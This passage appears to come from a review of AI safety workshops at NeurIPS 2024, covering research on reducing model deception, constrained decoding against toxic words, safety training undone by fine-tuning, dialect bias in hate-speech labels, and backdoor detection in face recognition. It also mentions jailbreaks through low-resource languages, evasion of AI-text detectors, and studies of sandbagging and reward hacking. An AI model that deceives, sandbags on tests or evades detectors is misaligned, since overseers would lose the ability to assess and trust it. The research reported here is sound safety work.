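It is less clear that the change in overlap caused the fall in deception. In Gemma, deception fell by about 90 points, but the overlap measure that the researchers used for the other two models stayed at 0.527. They then measured a different set of layers and found a change there. Those may be the right layers to measure, but choosing them after seeing the result makes the evidence weaker.

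They also tested the method in a simple simulated game, where one agent could benefit by leading another to a fake target. After training, the agent behaved much like one that had never had a reason to deceive, even though deception would still have benefited it. Both settings are very different from one in which a model hides its aims over a long period, which Carauleanu and colleagues propose testing next.

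### Keeping toxic text out, and letting it back in

*Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, 2024) provides the guarantee about banned words. The standard way to ban a word is to set its probability to zero whenever the model is about to write it. This always blocks the word, but it doesn't change the words already written. If a model has written "He's full of" and the next word would have been a swear word, blocking that word leaves an unfinished insult, which the model will probably complete some other way.

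Their method works on whole sentences. The model first writes a sentence freely, and the method then calculates, for each position, how likely every alternative word would be if the rest of the sentence stayed the same. It treats the positions as independent, which makes it feasible to calculate exactly which combinations of words obey the rule and to draw new sentences from them. In the researchers' example, "He's full of" becomes "He's full-time employed". Because the independence assumption distorts the probabilities, the method gives more weight to candidate sentences that the assumption made less likely than the original model would have, and picks among the candidates by weight. The output obeys the rule regardless of the number of candidates, and with enough of them it follows the model's own distribution over permitted sentences.

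On a standard set of prompts, Llama 3 8B had a 14.26% chance of producing something toxic in repeated attempts. Ordinary word banning reduced this to 12.47% and the new method to 11.04%, with no measurable difference in fluency between the two methods. On prompts that were themselves toxic, the figures were 38.3%, 32.4% and 28.0%. Even with the new method, more than a quarter of the toxic prompts still led to toxic text that contained none of the banned words. The method's proof is sound, but its specification is only a list of words, so it is a small example of what critics object to in guaranteed safe AI.

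The same method solved every Sudoku it was given, compared with 44.9% for GPT-4o mini and 26.2% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The rules of Sudoku were the constraint, so any answer the method could produce had to be right, which makes the result less impressive. Finding shortest paths on maps from the game *Warcraft* was a fairer test, because a path can be valid without being the shortest. On that task, the method raised the success rate from 62% to 78%.

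*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin and LeBrun, 2025) addresses the same problem with far fewer checks of the constraint. The number of checks depends on how much the constraint changes what the model would otherwise write, so the method gets faster as models get better.

Developers reduce toxicity mostly through training. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) examined whether that reduction lasts when models are trained further. They took six small open models that Google, Meta and Microsoft had already trained to follow instructions, and trained each a little more on Dolly, a public set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers with no deliberately toxic content. They then gave the models 2,400 prompts, many chosen to provoke toxic output, and scored the responses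 with a hate speech classifier.

| Toxic outputs | Original base model | Developer's tuned version | After Dolly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3 mini | not released | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | not released | 3.9% | 6.4% |

In five of the six models, harmless extra training undid much or all of the developer's work. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the models may have forgotten their safety training or picked up habits from the new data. Forgetting should move a model back towards its base model's rate, as happened with Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. Picking up new habits should bring all the models to a similar rate, and the results fit that a little too, since the six were between 0.6% and 6.3% before Dolly and between 5.8% and 8.8% after it.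 Gemma 2B finished well above its base model, which is hard to explain by forgetting alone. Six models and one dataset aren't enough to decide between the two explanations.

Versions that other people had fine-tuned and shared online were just as hard to predict. A Llama 2 variant advertised as uncensored produced toxic output 10% of the time, compared with 0.8% for a similar variant of Gemma 2. None of the shared models came with safety test results. The results cover only small models and one low-compute method of fine-tuning, and fine-tuning might weaken a larger model's safety training less.

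### Labels that change with the speaker

Hawkins and colleagues relied on a classifier to recognise hate speech, as many studies and online platforms do. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024) asked whether hate-speech labels depend on who seems to be speaking. They had four general-purpose language models label 3,000 sentences from online forums, 600 of them hateful. Then they marked each sentence as coming from an African-American, British, Indian, Jamaican or Singaporean speaker. One version stated this outright ("The Indian person said…"), and in the other Llama 3 8B rewrote the sentence in dialect. They counted a changed label as a flip.

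| Model | Accuracy on unmarked sentences | Flips, ethnicity stated | Flips, dialect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 95% | 12.4–24.0% | 12.1–15.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 96% | 3.0–3.7% | 8.9–12.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82% | 9.5–13.3% | 20.0–23.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 99% | 1.8–2.3% | 7.7–10.7% |

(The ranges run from the least to the most affected ethnicity.)

The stated-ethnicity results are the cleaner evidence because the sentence itself stays the same. Label changes fall sharply with model size. Llama 3 8B changed 24.0% of its labels when the speaker was identified as African-American and 12.7% when the speaker was identified as British, compared with 2.3% and 1.8% for GPT-4 Turbo.

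Dialect seems to matter more in three of the four models, but rewriting a sentence can change its meaning. In one example from Malik and colleagues, the original expresses a wish to shoot children "like a good American". The British version replaces the shooting with "a good ol' fashioned British bashing", and the label changes from hateful to not hateful. The change could reflect dialect bias, or it could occur because a beating is milder than a shooting. The researchers checked a sample of the rewrites and judged that they kept the original meaning. A better control would have been to reword the sentences without adding any dialect and count how many labels changed.

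Flips also include both harmless posts that the model now flags and hateful ones that it now misses, and the paper contradicts itself on which was more common. The British dialect caused about as many flips as the others, so the dialect figures don't by themselves show that the models treat marginalised groups worse.

### Backdoors in face recognition

The remaining talk was about face recognition, an unusual topic for a workshop on generative AI. Here the backdoor's trigger is a pattern in the picture that makes the system mistake one person for another. In *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection*, Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2024) proposed detecting such backdoors by running two separately trained systems side by side.

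A face recognition model turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for pictures of the same person. Embeddings from different models can't be compared directly, so the researchers trained a simple translator, e′ = We + c, which converts one model's embedding e into the other's format. If the translated embedding and the second model's own embedding point in nearly the same direction, the models agree. If not, one model may have a backdoor that the picture triggered. The method doesn't need access to either model's internals or a model known to be clean, but it can't work if both models contain the same backdoor.

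The method's performance depends on how many false alarms the operator will accept. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of clean pictures, it was close to useless. At 1%, it missed 22% of backdoor activations on average, and 49% in the worst pairing. At 5%, the worst pairing missed 13%, and most missed less than 5%. But at a border crossing, one of the uses that Unnervik and colleagues mention, a 5% false alarm rate would stop one honest traveller in 20.

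The idea would be difficult to apply to language models, because two chatbots can give quite different answers to the same question even when both work properly. Disagreement between them is therefore a much weaker sign that something is wrong than disagreement between face recognition systems, which should agree on who is in a picture.

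## Other safety workshops and panels at NeurIPS 2024

Liu and his co-organisers justified SafeGenAI partly by writing that no workshop had focused on the topic in the previous two years, but NeurIPS had hosted a very similar one almost exactly a year earlier.

### Was SafeGenAI the first of its kind?

The earlier workshop, *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)*, took place at NeurIPS on 16 December 2023 and listed safety among its aims, along with fairness, equity, accountability and transparency. In the best paper, which was about jailbreaks, Zheng-Xin Yong and two colleagues translated harmful requests into languages with little training text, and GPT-4 gave usable help 79% of the time. Andy Zou gave an invited talk called "Universal Jailbreaks". Posters covered privacy attacks, bias, hallucination and unlearning, which were all major subjects at SafeGenAI.

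Finn co-wrote one of the 2023 posters, about software that detects AI-written text. The researchers trained a language model to write text that a detector would score as human. After less than a day of training, one detector's AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.62. (AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random machine-written text as more suspicious than a random human one, so 0.5 is guesswork.)

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), held in Vienna in July 2024, provides more counterexamples. It hosted a workshop on the "Next Generation of AI Safety", with four 45-minute invited talks, two sessions of paper talks and two poster sessions (ICML, 2024). The organisers asked for work on content moderation, training methods and the safety of models already in use, so most of SafeGenAI's nine contributed talks would have fitted in. They also allowed 19 days between the paper deadline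 and the decisions, compared with about a week at SafeGenAI. Another ICML workshop, on trustworthy multimodal models and agents, had a six-person panel called *Security and Safety of AI Agents*. Just before the conference, and outside its official programme, 129 people attended the Vienna Alignment Workshop (*Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024*, 2024). Guaranteed safe AI was one of its subjects, and Stuart Russell and Jan Leike were among its 11 invited speakers.

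The novelty claim is true only with qualifications. SoLaR was about language models, while SafeGenAI also covered image generators and the use of generative models in science, and perhaps no earlier workshop had combined all three. In practice the difference was small, because eight of SafeGenAI's nine contributed talks were mainly about language models and the ninth was about face recognition. By 2024, SoLaR also invited papers on multimodal models and agents. Demand would have been a better argument for SafeGenAI than novelty, given how many papers it attracted.

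### Ten workshops in one weekend

At least ten of the 56 workshops NeurIPS lists for that weekend dealt with safety in a broad sense. Six ran at the same time on the Sunday, and some organisers had overlapping commitments. Bengio co-organised both SafeGenAI and a climate change workshop held the same day. Song was due to speak at SafeGenAI at 11:00 while her own workshop on agents was under way in another part of the convention centre.

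These are the four most similar to SafeGenAI:

| Workshop | Day | Subject | Invited talks | Panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeGenAI | Sunday | Safety of generative models of all kinds | 4 | None listed |
| SoLaR | Saturday | Language models and society | 5 | Bengio, Mitchell, Clune |
| Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents | Sunday | AI systems that act | 6 | Yes, names not listed |
| Red Teaming GenAI | Sunday | Finding flaws by attacking models | 7 | Schuster, Singer, Tamkin, Li |
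| Regulatable ML | Sunday | Machine learning and regulation | Not listed | Not listed |

SoLaR, in its second year, had the widest range of subjects. Its organisers wanted to bring safety researchers together with people who work on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics, and technical researchers together with policy specialists. The invited talks it listed included Zico Kolter on the robustness of language models, Been Kim on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), Rida Qadri on cultural diversity, Peter Henderson on law, and Hannah Rose Kirk on using randomised trials to study AI's effects on society from inside the UK government.

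The 71 papers were just as varied. At least six have titles about law or governance, including two on who is liable when an AI agent causes damage. Three are about sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. A developer who relies on tests to find dangerous abilities could miss them in a model that sandbags.

The organisers of the agents workshop noted that developers were giving language models tools, memory and the ability to plan. They were also concerned about what happens when many such systems interact, and they wanted to turn these worries into concrete research agendas. SafeGenAI's papers mostly didn't cover these topics. The invited speakers were João Henriques, David Bau, Been Kim, David Krueger, Daniel Kang and Yu Su (NeurIPS, *Invited talk 1*, 2024, to *Invited Talk 6*, 2024). Kim had also spoken at SoLaR the day before, and Krueger was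 one of SoLaR's organisers.

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws before others do. The organisers of Red Teaming GenAI argued that safety benchmarks go out of date as developers tailor their models to them, so testers need to keep looking for new failures. Their tentative schedule included seven invited talks, the results of a competition and a 45-minute panel. NeurIPS's *Panel Discussion* (2024) lists the panellists as Roei Schuster, Yaron Singer, Alex Tamkin and Bo Li, who helped organise both this workshop and the one on agents. The workshop was the closest match to SafeGenAI's largest group of papers, those on attacks and defences.

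Regulatable ML brought machine learning researchers and policy experts together to discuss the technical, policy and fair use problems that come up when governments regulate models. SafeGenAI's list of topics included ethics but not law.

Evaluating Evaluations, a workshop on measuring the social effects of generative AI, also held a panel. AIhub's *#NeurIPS social media round-up part 2* (2024) reproduces a post by the researcher Hanna Wallach, who named the panellists as Abeba Birhane, Abigail Jacobs, Su Lin Blodgett and Lee Wan Sie. Judging by the time of the post, the panel overlapped with SafeGenAI's invited talks.

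Many researchers took the same work to several of these workshops. The *Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents* workshop lists 27 papers by author, and ten of them have the same authors as a paper at SoLaR. Three teams at SafeGenAI, led by McKee-Reid (reward hacking), Mathew (hidden messages) and Brown (agents that improve other agents), had presented work on the same subjects at SoLaR the day before. Mathew's and Brown's teams also appear in the agents programme. This was allowed, but adding up the papers at each workshop would overstate how much safety research there was.

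SafeGenAI differed from the other workshops mostly in its size and speakers. It accepted more than twice as many papers as SoLaR and wasn't limited to one kind of system or one method. It also gave 80 minutes to Bengio and Tegmark, two of the best-known people warning about AGI, but only the other workshops scheduled time to debate such warnings in public.

### SoLaR's panel on whether to pursue AGI

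The panel most relevant to Bengio's and Tegmark's concerns took place at SoLaR on Saturday afternoon, from 3:20 to 4:20. Jakob Foerster moderated, and the panellists were Bengio, Margaret Mitchell and Jeff Clune. The panel's only connection to SafeGenAI was Bengio, who was involved in both.

According to NeurIPS's *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2024), the panel was to discuss "whether or not it is socially responsible to continue the pursuit" of language models that are "AGI-like, more capable and more general-purpose". The organisers considered the question timely because several leading AI companies were openly trying to build such models.

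*NeurIPS 2024 Wrapped* (2024), a muckrAIkers podcast episode recorded eight days after the discussion, calls it "a spicy SoLaR panel" and spends almost 17 minutes on it. The episode's notes don't list who argued what, and no open recording or transcript of the panel has been found. The positions below therefore come from what the panellists published or said elsewhere, and may differ from what the audience heard.

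**Bengio** spoke about AGI again a few weeks later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Digital Watch's *The Dawn of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) reports that he called for regulation and for massive investment in safety alongside developing capabilities. Andrew Ng, on the same panel, wanted to pursue AGI as a tool to empower people, within existing regulations. RCR Wireless describes what seems to be the same debate, which ended with the audience split on whether AI development should slow down. Ng said the benefits massively outweighed the risks, while Bengio and Yejin Choi, another of SoLaR's organisers, urged more caution.

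Bengio doesn't object to very capable AI as such, since his own Scientist AI proposal would need plenty of capability.

**Mitchell**, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, objects to AGI as a goal. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025), which she co-wrote two months after the panel, argues that talk of AGI makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals. It describes six traps, including an illusion of consensus, in which people believe they agree because they use the same word for different things, and a "goal lottery", in which a goal wins through incentives or luck rather than because anyone has shown it is worth pursuing. Mitchell also opposes some systems regardless of what they are called. According to SCTY, she told a safety conference in early 2025 that nobody should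 develop fully autonomous AI agents.

**Clune** is harder to place. He had argued since 2019 that building algorithms that produce better AI is a promising route to general AI. In August 2024 he and Foerster were among the creators of The AI Scientist, a system meant to carry out machine learning research from the first idea to the finished paper. This work looks like support for the pursuit, but in May 2024 Clune had also joined Bengio, Song and others in a *Science* article on extreme AI risks, in which they asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. He presumably thinks the pursuit can be responsible if enough safety work goes with it.

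On this evidence, Bengio and Mitchell might both have answered "no" to the panel's question, but for different reasons. Bengio's case is about the threat from AGI, so it depends on AGI being achievable. Mitchell's would hold even if AGI turned out to be impossible, because the field would then have wasted its effort. They would also disagree about particular systems. A very general AI that only answered questions might satisfy Bengio, but it would still be an attempt at the kind of all-purpose system that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to stop treating as the main goal.

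The paper's argument only partly answers the panel's question, which covered more capable and more general models as well as AGI. A company can build such models without agreeing with anyone on what "AGI" means. Bengio's argument has a practical weakness. Capabilities and safety research can grow together for years without safety ever catching up, so investing in both doesn't give a developer a criterion for when to stop.

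### What came afterwards

SafeGenAI doesn't seem to have had a second edition, as the Safe Generative AI Workshop home page describes only the 2024 meeting. SoLaR moved to COLM, a conference on language models. COLM's *Third Workshop on Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR) 2025* (2025) lists the workshop for 10 October 2025 in Montreal. David Duvenaud, an invited speaker, argued in the title of his talk that "alignment is not enough", because institutions and states might seek power after AGI arrives.

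One of the safety workshops at NeurIPS 2025, in San Diego, dealt only with the misuse of AI in biology. NeurIPS's *Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI* (2025) lists eight invited speakers, with Bengio first and Henderson, who had spoken at SoLaR in 2024, second. One paper was about jailbreaking models that generate DNA sequences. Another proposed removing dangerous material from a model's training data, so that people who download the model can't easily undo its safeguards. Attacks and unlearning had also been popular subjects at SafeGenAI, which wasn't limited to one threat.

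The Center for AI Safety and the UK AI Security Institute organised a social event that, according to NeurIPS, began with a half-hour panel on agent safety. The Schwartz Reisman Institute announced a meeting for 3 December on culture, economics and governance after AGI in *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*. Duvenaud said that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible way for human interests to be respected once AGI exists.

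The main conference seems to have had much less of this. In *My Trip to NeurIPS 2025*, BorisTheBrave (2025) estimated that about half a dozen posters, or 0.1% of the total, were specifically about safety, and added that few attendees seemed to know what AGI stands for. One keynote speaker, Zeynep Tufekci, did talk about how AI could damage society. BorisTheBrave, who had just joined the safety research group Timaeus, found much more at the workshops and side events, including a lively one on interpretability.

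That is one visitor's impression of a conference with 29,000 attendees, and the 0.1% is probably too low, because a paper on jailbreaks or interpretability could easily be listed under another heading. But even a strict count of the 2024 workshops, with only SafeGenAI, SoLaR, Red Teaming GenAI and the one on agents, comes to four of the 56, or 7%. The comparison is rough, since the years and definitions differ, but the estimate for posters would have to be about 70 times higher to match.
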